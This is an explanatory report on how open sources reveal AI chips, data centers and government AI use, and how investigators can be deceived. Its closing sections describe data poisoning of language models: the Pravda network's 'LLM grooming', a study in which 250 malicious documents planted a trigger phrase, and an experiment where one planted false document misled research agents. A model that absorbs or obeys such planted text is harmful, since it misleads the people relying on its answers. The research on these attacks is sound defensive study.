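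The tenders show that some PLA units want American chips anyway. In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100s for electromagnetic and infrared modeling with the help of Chinese language models. US rules bar the export of H100s to China without a license. In July, another request specified a server with H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Naming these chips in tenders suggests that the units consider them usable.

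But Huang said "can't rely", and a military can buy something it would be unwise to depend on. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers. If the laboratory lost them, it could probably finish its modeling more slowly on other chips. A weapon that needed Nvidia's support in wartime would be a better test of Huang's claim, but none of the chip requests McFaul and Bresnick describe is for such a weapon. They also found that many PLA tenders require domestic technology, as we would expect if Huang is right.

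One of McFaul and Bresnick's examples is weaker than they suggest. They describe a PLA unit as seeking controlled American hardware when, in July 2024, it asked to rent supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide "NVIDIA V100 or A100 GPU compute resources". The A100 was restricted by then, but the V100 is a much older and slower chip, and a supplier might have met the requirement with V100s alone.

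McFaul and Bresnick say they can't assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips. They mention hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. If there were 500 requests for 16 chips each, and suppliers filled every one, the PLA would have received 8,000 chips. That is less than 3% of Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the number smuggled into China through 2025. Open tenders are therefore probably a minor route for restricted chips, but the PLA could be getting many more through secret contracts or from civilian companies.

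The better argument against Huang concerns AI models. PLA units have asked for systems that use DeepSeek's models to translate documents, practice cyberattacks and control unmanned vehicles in groups. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on Nvidia chips, so the PLA can benefit from American hardware without owning any. How much it benefits depends on how good the models would have been if DeepSeek had been limited to Chinese chips. The tenders can't show this, although it is central to McFaul and Bresnick's case for export controls.

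Huang has since become less definite. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that he had once seemed certain that China wasn't using American chips to train its weapons, but gave no such assurance when lawmakers questioned him on December 1. Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told a Senate committee that China, like every other global power, wants the most sophisticated AI chips, and that no company can stop smuggling alone. He neither repeated nor withdrew his claim about the PLA in the written statement.

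### A contract in Xinjiang

A signed contract is better evidence than a request, but it doesn't show that the equipment was used. In May, C4ADS (2026) published a study of data centers in Xinjiang, where China's government has subjected the Uyghur minority to mass surveillance and detention. One of the study's main documents is a 2024 government contract for the Yanqi Vocational Technical School, which belongs to a paramilitary organization under US sanctions. The contract specifies American processors and graphics cards, along with facial recognition hardware, for a system to track students' movements and meals and check that they keep curfew.

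C4ADS writes that the technology "tracks" the students in real time. The contract is good evidence that the authorities intended this and arranged to pay for it. Showing that the system works would require more evidence, such as an acceptance report, a photograph of the equipment or an account from a student. The study's wider claim that American and Taiwanese technology continues to flow into surveillance in the region calls for the same caution, because it rests partly on government documents that mention such technology.

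The contract also shows a gap in the export controls on AI chips that a search for smuggled chips would miss. The chips it specifies fall below the controls' performance limits, so the rules for advanced chips would not have stopped the sale. C4ADS concludes that the controls don't adequately cover surveillance technology, and the contract supports that conclusion even if the school never installed the system.

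### Sixteen chips and a satellite company

Sometimes the evidence comes from papers in which researchers report the chips they used. *CGEarthEye*, published by Yi, Cheng and colleagues in July 2025, describes an AI model for analyzing satellite images, including classifying land, recognizing objects and detecting changes. The researchers work for Chang Guang Satellite Technology, the Chinese company that operates the Jilin-1 satellites. They report training the model for 150 days on sixteen Nvidia A800s, the Chinese-market version of the older A100 chip.

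Researchers have little reason to invent a detail like this, so the paper is strong evidence that the company used the chips. It doesn't show when or from whom the company got them. The US tightened its restrictions in October 2023 to cover the A800, but Nvidia could lawfully sell it to many Chinese customers before then. Yi and colleagues trained the model on images from every quarter of 2023, so they can't have trained on the full collection until the end of that year, after the restrictions were tightened. That isn't evidence of smuggling, because the company could have bought the chips earlier.

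CNBC reported on the paper on December 3, 2026, and connected it to the war with Iran. According to *American chips, Iranian strikes* (Stephen N R, 2026), that connection depends on an earlier Financial Times report citing Iranian military documents. In that account, Iran's Revolutionary Guards agreed in September 2024 to pay about $36.6 million for control of a satellite from the Chinese network, and later used it to watch American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. China's foreign ministry denied the report.

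| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Chang Guang trained an image model on sixteen A800s | The researchers' own paper |
| Iran controlled one of the satellites | Iranian documents cited by the Financial Times; China denied the report |
| Iran used the satellite to watch American bases | The same newspaper report |
| The model analyzed images used in Iranian attacks | None made public |
| The chips reached China illegally | None made public; the purchase date is unknown |

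CNBC acknowledged that it was unclear whether anyone had used the model on the images associated with the attacks. The Defiant's *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (2026) likewise concludes that the available records don't establish that Iran used the model. Nvidia told CNBC that its sales to Chinese customers had complied with American export rules. Nothing in the paper contradicts this, but outsiders would need the sales records to confirm it.

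In May 2026, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Chang Guang, accusing it of supplying images that supported Iranian military operations. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, also describes the company as linked to the PLA. The sanctions add to the evidence that Chang Guang helped Iran, but they don't show that Nvidia's chips contributed to an attack. The company could have sold images without running them through this model, and a human analyst can find an airbase in a sharp photograph without AI.

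Sixteen chips running for 150 days provide 57,600 chip-hours, about 2% of what DeepSeek reported for V3. Comparing imports with data center capacity would not reveal a purchase that small. When senators questioned Huang on the day of CNBC's report, he said that "knowing the end users is a very complicated problem" and that Nvidia had no system for it. For a model like this one, a researcher's description of the hardware may be the only public trace. Investigators could also check later papers from the laboratory that requested sixteen H100s for mentions of the chips.

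### Public contracts in the United States and Britain

Investigators can find more records in democracies that require agencies to report their spending. US federal agencies post most of their larger contract solicitations on SAM.gov, and USAspending.gov lists awards by agency and supplier. Both sites are free to search.

The most common mistake with these records is confusing what an agency may spend with what it has spent. A contract's ceiling is the most it can be worth, an obligation is money the agency has legally committed, and an outlay is money it has paid. In June 2025, for example, the Defense Department announced an agreement with OpenAI that had a ceiling of $200 million. The same announcement listed just under $2 million, about 1% of the ceiling, as obligated at the time of the award.

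Searching for a developer's name also misses many purchases, because agencies often buy software through resellers. An award for an AI model may list only the reseller's name and a vague description such as "software licenses". Classified contracts are also missing, and Defense Department awards appear on USAspending.gov only after a 90-day delay.

Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, requires public bodies to publish documents at more stages of a purchase. They post notices on the Find a Tender website when they plan a large purchase, invite bids, choose a supplier, sign the contract and make major changes to it. For most contracts worth more than £5 million, they must also publish the contract, with any sensitive parts removed, and report at least once a year on how the supplier is doing against its targets. Those reports could show whether a system works, which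 a tender rarely does, but the buyer writes them and may not want to admit that it chose badly.

### Registers of government AI

Contract records can't show every use of AI, since a department may build its own tool or switch on an AI feature in software it already has. Some governments therefore keep registers of the AI they use. US federal agencies publish annual inventories, although the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to list their individual uses. British departments are supposed to publish a record for any algorithmic tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about people, with exemptions for matters such as national security.

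A register is good evidence that the listed tools exist, because an agency has little reason to invent a tool, but the register doesn't reliably show that the list is complete. Investigators can test its completeness by looking for AI contracts with no matching entry.

In November 2024, after the British government had said that its register would become mandatory for departments, the Guardian compared the register with contract records. Public bodies had bought dozens of AI and algorithmic services, but the register listed only nine systems. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that the number had risen to only 33 by January 2025. The government's announcement had not yet produced anything like a full public record, although the gap between purchases and entries is not a count of missing entries, because some purchases would not have met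 the register's criteria.

In January 2026, Wired used a US Department of Homeland Security inventory and contract data to investigate Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app that immigration agents use to identify people on the street. According to the inventory, the Japanese technology company NEC supplied the app, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had been using it since May 2025. Wired also found an earlier $23.9 million contract between NEC and the department for facial recognition software.

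The inventory let reporters compare ICE's conduct with the White House's assurance that agencies would assess the risks of "high-impact" AI. According to ICE's own entry, its assessment was still unfinished eight months after agents began using the app, which they had already used on the public. This didn't prove a breach, because the White House's rules had given agencies until April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place.

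404 Media revealed the app in June 2025, using leaked emails, seven months before the department published the app's inventory entry.

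## What investigators have not found

Reporters could check Britain's register of government AI against contract records, but nobody has a complete list of the world's AI data centers, so investigators who look for these sites have to estimate how many they have missed. The estimate matters because some people want to use open sources to show that no one is secretly training a powerful AI model. A search can support that conclusion only if it would probably have found such a project.

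### How much of the world's compute has a known address

Coverage is the share of relevant sites, chips or contracts that an investigation has found. Investigators can count what they have found, but they need separate evidence to estimate the total. For data centers, Epoch AI derives total computing capacity from its estimates of chip sales, then calculates the share at sites in its database. On December 3, 2026, it put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. For every 100 H100-equivalents at sites in the database, there are probably between 27 and 233 elsewhere.

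Much of the missing capacity is probably not hidden, because Epoch AI researches the largest sites first and mostly leaves out older ones. It says the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. Other sites are so obscure that no news report, rumor or existing database mentions them. The 46% figure doesn't distinguish between sites the researchers haven't got to yet and sites they couldn't find.

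In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten gave a much lower figure, writing that Epoch AI had identified sites with 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Their figure is lower mostly because they cite the 2025 version of the database, which Epoch AI launched with 13 American sites holding about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. They also seem to have combined an old share with a newer total, since 2.5 million is only 12% of 20.2 million. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and it has since grown to 96 sites. The rise to 46% shows that Epoch AI has researched many more sites, but not that hidden ones have become easier to find.

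Investigators know more about who owns the chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to particular companies. Of the rest, it attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

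The limit is not very reassuring, because a million chips as powerful as H100s would nearly match Colossus 2, the site with the most computing capacity in the database. The limit also assumes that no known owner is hiding chips. A company with several million chips could put 100,000 of them in an unlisted building without changing the number of chips that have a known owner.

### When finding nothing is evidence

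Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret 100 MW site, searches for it and finds nothing. If p is the chance the analyst started with, and d is the chance that the search would have found a real site, the new chance is

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd).

An analyst who thinks there is a 20% chance that a site exists should lower that estimate to about 2% after a search finds nothing, if the search had a 90% chance of finding a real site. If the search had only a 30% chance, the estimate should fall only to 15%.

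Using Epoch AI's 46% for d would be a mistake. The owners of most sites in its database announced them or did little to hide them, so the chance of finding a secret site is probably lower. But a team that spent a month on one province could do better there than a worldwide database. Anyone who reports finding nothing should therefore say where they looked, how sharp their images were, and how many known sites of the same size the same search would have found.

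### The argument that nobody can hide frontier AI

Many people think that a frontier AI project is simply too big to hide. Their argument has five steps:

1. Frontier AI needs vast compute.
2. That compute sits in large sites.
3. Large sites are visible from outside.
4. Someone looks at them.
5. Whoever looks recognizes the site and works out who is using it.

The argument holds only if all five steps hold. If each step had a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole argument would have a 59% chance.

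Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024. Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents that September, and Colossus 2 now has 1.1 million. But a single training run may need far fewer chips. Anthropic's Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, drawing roughly 10 MW, could perform that many in about 11 months at 17% of its peak 8-bit speed, the rate worked out earlier for DeepSeek-V3.

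Developers have good reason to put their chips together, because chips in a training run constantly exchange results. The 96 sites in the database average 157 MW of IT power, and by Epoch AI's figures the five largest account for about a quarter of the total. This is weak evidence that most compute is in large sites, since Epoch AI looks for large sites first. Epoch AI also estimates that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but this adds little evidence because one company can spread its chips over hundreds of buildings.

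Cooling equipment usually makes a large site visible, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites above 10 MW mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. But they say investigators can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Investigators also have to distinguish AI sites from other large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, probably too low, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. Power records wouldn't easily show which sites are used for AI, because other businesses also draw a lot of power around the clock. For example, the US government has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW.

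Epoch AI can miss even a huge data center because it usually depends on someone else noticing the site first. That works well where a new data center attracts investors, local reporters and angry neighbors, and less well in a closed industrial zone. Searching satellite images of a whole country would depend less on publicity, but such images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, as FAS has warned.

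Linking a site to its user is the least reliable step. Epoch AI's table of record-holding sites lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, although the site belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. An analyst who assumed that the owner was the user would credit the chips to the wrong developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the total power capacity that OpenAI disclosed rather than on adding up the capacity of individual buildings. A developer can also hide a training run in a publicly known building.

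The argument is convincing for a new gigawatt campus in Ohio, at least for the building itself, but much less so for a project that can use small sites, unusual places or fewer chips.

### Many small sites

In distributed training, several data centers each train a copy of the same model on different data and regularly combine the changes. The less often they do this, the slower their connections can be. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centers, so the approach works for frontier models, though Google had large sites and a very fast private network.

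*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a training run on 100,000 H100s split evenly among 20 sites. Each site would need about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and would be small enough that satellite detection is doubtful. Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training to be practical for a state that wants to break an agreement, and they argue that a state could afford it even if it cost 30% more than using one site. The state might not have to build new data centers, because hundreds of existing ones have enough power for a cluster of 5,000 chips.

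Having more sites also gives investigators more chances to find one. If each of the 20 had an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. But a 6 MW building with 5,000 AI chips looks like an ordinary business. An investigator who found it would still have to discover that 19 other sites were being used for the same model, and satellite images would not show that.

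Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings. They estimate that more than 80% of data center power goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who visited every data center would waste most of their time. Fewer than 20 factories can make the chips, and a state that wants 100,000 of them needs chips from those factories even if it spreads them across many buildings.

### Under the sea

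An underwater data center needs no cooling towers, the feature that reveals most sites on land. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly use one for a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. It estimates that the data center would need 150 to 200 MW and 75 to 100 sealed pods, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, since undersea cables already carry far more electricity than that and seawater cools very well.

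Repairs would be much harder underwater. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Common repairs include cleaning fiber cables and reseating their connectors by hand. Nobody can do this in a sealed pod without lifting it out of the water. A state could install many spare parts and connections instead, but the project would take longer and cost more.

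Nobody has built anything close to this. Microsoft's largest underwater trial, which ended in 2020, had 864 servers, no GPUs and 240 kilowatts of power. The Chinese company Highlander runs the only commercial underwater data centers. Its site near Shanghai was operating at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026 and is only partly submerged.

A finished site would be difficult to detect. Teague and colleagues calculate that a current of 0.17 meters a second would limit surface warming to 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. In calm water the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C, so a state would avoid lakes and sheltered bays. A microphone would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers to pick up the hum of the site's transformers. That usually means entering the country's territorial waters, and ships, wind farms and pumping stations make similar sounds.

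Construction and maintenance would be easier to notice. The world has only about 60 cable-laying ships, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can install heavy power cables. Cable-laying ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help find one that has switched its transmitter off. A state that finished laying the cable before anyone was watching would avoid being noticed during construction, but it would still have to send ships for repairs.

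Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could hide chips on the seabed, but that hiding them on land would be much easier. Sites on land are therefore the greater worry. A state could put the chips in a mine, or in a building that looks like a factory, where trucks and workers come and go every day and technicians can reach a broken cable in minutes. The paper's calculations are rough, but the comparison doesn't depend on exact numbers, because repairs are easier in a building than on the seabed.

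### Needing fewer chips

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated these gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. Scher and Thiergart use an older estimate of about threefold. If the gain is g a year, then

compute needed after t years = compute needed now ÷ gᵗ.

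A model that needs 100,000 H100s today would need 10,000 after about 25 months at the older rate, or 15 months at the newer one. Each year, chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. Together, these trends would cut the power needed from 100 MW, which is easy to detect, to 10 MW in 12 to 18 months.

Nobody knows whether these rates will last, and a secret project might not learn the best methods as soon as they appear. The leaders also keep advancing, so a project with a tenth of their compute would reach each level of ability one to two years after them, even if it copied all their methods. A project that far behind may be an acceptable risk if people are worried about a rival getting ahead, but it is a serious problem if the danger lies in a fixed ability, such as designing a biological weapon, because reaching that ability takes less compute every year.

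Treaty designers can respond by lowering the limit on training, but violations then become harder to see. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals with strict limits on the number of operations used in training. The limit was 10²⁴ in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. The table shows the smallest site that could reach each limit in about 11 months, assuming H100s that run at the DeepSeek rate and draw about one kilowatt each.

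| Training limit (operations) | H100s needed | Power | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-meter container |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 10 MW | Near the limit of satellite detection |
| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | 100 MW | Usually recognizable if nobody hides it |

Satellite images could help enforce the two loosest proposals but would be almost useless for the strictest, because someone violating it could work from a container.

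### Where permits are scarce

Outsiders know much more about American sites than about Chinese ones. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites then in the database were in China. It attributes the low count to the limits of what open sources can verify, not to where companies are building. China therefore has 3.5% of the listed sites, but 5.5% of the world's chips by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. Comparing a share of sites with a share of chips is crude, but the real gap may be wider, because the chip figures may leave out smuggled chips and Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States.

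Investigators have estimated the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia without American-style permit filings. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI lists regulatory filings among its sources for Google's Omaha site, but for Horinger it used satellite images, company statements and estimates of which chips were available. It dated the opening of one building from the colored smears of turning fans in the images, and took water vapor above the cooling towers nine months later as a sign that the building was still running.

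The only official document in Epoch AI's timeline for the Horinger campus is a local government notice that a second building had passed a completion step around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI allowed three more months to install servers and estimated that the building would open on December 22. An American permit might have listed the generators and the planned number of buildings years earlier. According to one unconfirmed report, the campus could grow to 50 buildings, and outsiders have no good way to check.

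Missing records also make it harder to estimate computing capacity from power. An analyst who correctly measured Horinger's 170 MW of IT power but assumed chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 would estimate about 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times too high. Epoch AI avoids this error by assuming that Huawei uses its own weaker Ascend chips. Epoch also assumes that the racks are 76% full, the reported average for the wider Horinger area.

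Finding nothing is therefore weaker evidence of absence in China than in Texas, though not all American permits are online either. Still, a very large site can become known almost anywhere. For example, the fifth-largest site in the database, with 473 MW of IT power, is in Malaysia.

### What treaty proposals ask of open sources

Several groups have proposed ways for states to check that other states are obeying an agreement to limit AI. None thinks open sources would be enough. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellite surveillance, and all six also include on-site inspectors.

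*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides verification into two tasks. States have to check that declared chips are doing what their owners say, and that nobody is using undeclared ones. Open sources can help with undeclared chips by revealing a suspicious building, but they can hardly help with declared chips, because checking those requires knowing what happens inside them.

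The paper proposes six layers of checks, each of which could ideally detect a violation by itself. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower protections, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. Satellite images and open-source intelligence are only supplements, because a state could evade them even if investigators did everything right.

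Baker and colleagues put inspections for undeclared clusters in the same category. Inspectors need a suspected building to visit, and satellite images can't show what is inside it. The two methods are much more useful together, because images or news reports can give inspectors an address where they can go in and count the chips.

Open sources can also make the other checks work better. A state that wants to hide a facility from satellites has to build it underground, underwater or in disguise, which means hiring more people who might talk. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. Not everyone on such a project would have to know about a violation, and automation may reduce the number of people needed. Still, a project is harder to keep secret if it needs specialist builders and engineers than if it needs only rented space.

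The proposals differ on how ready the tools are. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, though some would need major investment. Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve several difficult problems. Scher and Thiergart say physical inspections could begin immediately if states allowed them.

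Koopmanschap and Barten worry most about hidden sites, where they expect an agreement to become unenforceable first as violations require less compute. But if a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory, investigators would mainly have to find the chips sold before the treaty began. A public record of where chips were in 2026 would then give inspectors a place to start, even if it covered only half of them.

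Inspectors also need permission to enter. If a state shut out AI inspectors, as Iran did with the IAEA's, other countries would have to rely on their intelligence agencies, people willing to talk, and whatever outsiders could still see.

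## How investigators can be deceived or denied evidence

Investigators can miss a data center because nobody has looked in the right place or because someone has interfered with the evidence. Interference can also make them believe something false about it. People can hide something, withhold evidence by removing it or refusing to sell it, forge evidence, or discredit true evidence by calling it fake. Most of the best-documented recent cases come from the Iran war of 2026 and do not involve AI companies, but investigators who check those companies rely on the same satellites, databases and search tools.

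| Interference | Case from war or nuclear monitoring | Case concerning AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | A new roof over a destroyed building at Isfahan, purpose unknown | Chip shipments that smugglers allegedly misdescribed |
| Withholding | Planet Labs' halt to images of the Middle East | Chinese military tenders that are no longer online |
| Forging | AI-made satellite images of bomb damage | The alleged "dummy" servers in the Supermicro case |
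| Discrediting | A real photograph of a Tehran crowd that an X user called AI-generated | No clear case |

### Hiding

Al Jazeera's *US satellite firm Planet Labs announces blackout on war on Iran images* includes a satellite image from February 1, 2026, that shows a new roof over a previously destroyed building at Iran's Isfahan nuclear site. The caption doesn't give the roof's purpose, and the image can't show whether Iran wanted to block the view from above or was repairing the building.

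The roof at least showed that something had changed, so inspectors would know where to ask questions. Installing AI chips in an existing warehouse changes the outside much less.

Investigators also need to check claims about concealment. During the war, social media posts said Iran had fooled its enemies with aircraft painted on the ground. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral "Satellite" Images* found no Iranian confirmation of the story.

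### Closed databases and satellite archives

Public evidence can later become unavailable. In the spring of 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off many foreign universities from parts of its collection, such as dissertations. The data provider Wind stopped giving some foreign clients detailed ownership records for Chinese companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that May that American think tanks, including CSET, had helped prompt the restrictions by publishing studies based on such sources. The military tenders behind CSET's 2026 study are no longer online either, although a website may delete old notices for ordinary reasons.

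Satellite companies can also restrict access to their archives. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, Planet Labs, a Californian company with the world's largest fleet of Earth-imaging satellites, began delaying its images of the Middle East by four days. On March 6 a researcher found that images of the Iranian coast they had viewed a day earlier had disappeared, according to Hvylya's *Planet Labs extends satellite blackout over Middle East*, which relays a report in The Economist. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reported on March 10 that the delay had grown to two weeks and that Planet's main American competitor, Vantor, was also delaying or blocking images.

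On April 4 Planet Labs told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of the conflict region taken from March 9 onward. Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026) reports that the company was complying with a US government request, which Planet said had gone to all satellite image providers. Vantor, another satellite company, had described its own controls on imagery as voluntary, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

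Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using the images to attack the US and its allies. That is plausible, since a recent image can help someone aim a missile, but the restriction also made it harder to examine American conduct. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing about 175 people, most of them children. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) describes how reporters used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had struck the school, and used videos to identify the weapon as probably an American Tomahawk.

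Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, said in the same article that the delay mainly made investigators less certain in the short term. They could still use old images to work out where a video was filmed, but they had to qualify their claims about new damage.

The blackout also affected checks on AI. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reports that Planet's restricted area included the Gulf states. The five-gigawatt campus and Khazna's data centers are in one of those states, the UAE. Under the April policy, an investigator checking when work at Khazna's AUH8 site had stopped and resumed could not have bought Planet images taken on or after March 9. The free Sentinel-2 images were not detailed enough to count cooling fans.

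An investigator can't infer anything about a particular site from an imagery blackout that covers its whole region. But if a provider withheld images of a single data center while selling images of nearby sites, the investigator would have a reason to ask why.

### Fake satellite images

In the first days of the US-Iran war, the *Tehran Times*, a state-aligned English-language newspaper, posted "before" and "after" satellite images of what it called an American radar in Qatar. The "after" image appeared to show the radar destroyed. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reported on March 9 that this image was an old Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain, altered with AI.

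Fact-checkers exposed the fake by comparing it with older images. DW's *Fact check* (2026) matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth image from February 10, 2025; the vehicles were in the same positions in both. Buildings changed shape in the "after" picture. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* notes structures at the top and bottom that were missing from the "before" picture, and reports that Google's SynthID tool found the invisible watermark that Google adds to its AI-generated images.

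The newspaper's post had more than 950,000 views when DW checked it in late March. AI Incident Database's *Tehran Times* says the image reportedly gained millions of views across several posts. These totals don't show how quickly the image spread or how many viewers believed it.

The image was false, but Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain. Genuine images from Planet and the European company Airbus showed damage there. Someone who debunked the picture and concluded that the base was untouched would have been wrong. The misinformation researcher Alexios Mantzarlis said in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* that AI-generated material misleads people most when it appears alongside real material.

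Other forgers impersonated a trusted source. DW describes an account on X that posed as MizarVision, a satellite intelligence company in Shanghai, and put the company's watermark on an image of burning fuel tanks in Qatar. The tank layout was real, but the smoke plumes were nearly identical. MizarVision had already said that it had no accounts on X, so checking who ran the account would have exposed the fake without any image analysis.

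Forged satellite images are older than generative AI. Russia faked some in 2014 after a Malaysian airliner was shot down over Ukraine. AI makes such forgeries easier to produce, and most people have seen too few real satellite images to notice a small change.

A fake image of a data center under construction could be harder to expose than the one from Bahrain. Apart from the damage, a military base should look much as it did a year ago, so an old image reveals invented buildings. An investigator would need another image from about the same date to check a construction site, because new buildings are expected there.

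### The Pravda network

Forgers can plant text as well as pictures. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages. The network put out more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a European language model. Few people seem to read them. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, suspected that the articles were really meant for AI systems, and named the tactic "LLM grooming".

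A chatbot may find such text when it searches the web, in which case its developer can block the site. The developer may also include the text in training data, where it is much harder to remove.

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33.55% of cases, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no answer in the rest.

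Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower figures. They put 13 questions to four chatbots from Manchester and Bern, repeating each question to allow for chance. Of the 416 answers they collected, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a site in the Pravda network, but only four of those used it to support the falsehood.

Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safeguards, and for counting some answers as repetition even though the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. Their own study is small because its 416 answers cover only 13 questions. The 5% and the 33.55% come from different questions and scoring rules, so neither is a general rate at which chatbots repeat propaganda.

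The more useful finding is that all 34 citations were in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues call such gaps "data voids" and argue that these gaps, rather than deliberate grooming, explain the results. But the two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist who publishes on a subject that nobody else covers will supply most of what a search finds, whether or not they meant to influence a chatbot.

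Data voids are common in investigations of AI. Hardly anyone writes about a particular Malaysian server importer or a county's generator permits, so a few invented pages could dominate the search results. Researchers have used invented pages like these to fool AI search tools.

The evidence on training data is newer and less settled. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive contained 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

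DFRLab says this will "almost certainly" skew future models, but its own tests had mixed results. One of Meta's Llama models could complete an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word when given the opening. The same model could not reproduce any text from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. Being in the archive is evidently not enough for a model to reproduce a text. DFRLab could not test Pravda's effect because most of the network's articles appeared after the model's training data ended.

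DFRLab also cites a 2025 study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. The documents made models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, which is different from changing their answers about a war or a company.

Developers can filter such text out of training data. The training data for *TildeOpen LLM* excludes the Pravda network's sites and other domains under EU sanctions. Filtering works only for sites that someone has already identified, and it can miss text that has moved elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda sites among the sources cited on Wikipedia. An investigator who finds the same claim on Wikipedia and a Pravda site may therefore have only one source.

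### One false document

The Pravda network has published millions of articles, but experiments from 2026 suggest that one well-targeted document can mislead a research agent.

*DRNOISE* (2026) gave agents 100 questions that they could answer only by combining records. One question was which supplier had a current safety certificate and had delivered all its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records led to the answer. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking document that directly stated a wrong answer and left everything else in place.

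Four strong models answered 82% to 96% of the questions correctly without the false document and 1% to 26% with it. GPT-5.4 still retrieved at least one truthful record every time, but it stopped searching sooner, after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1.

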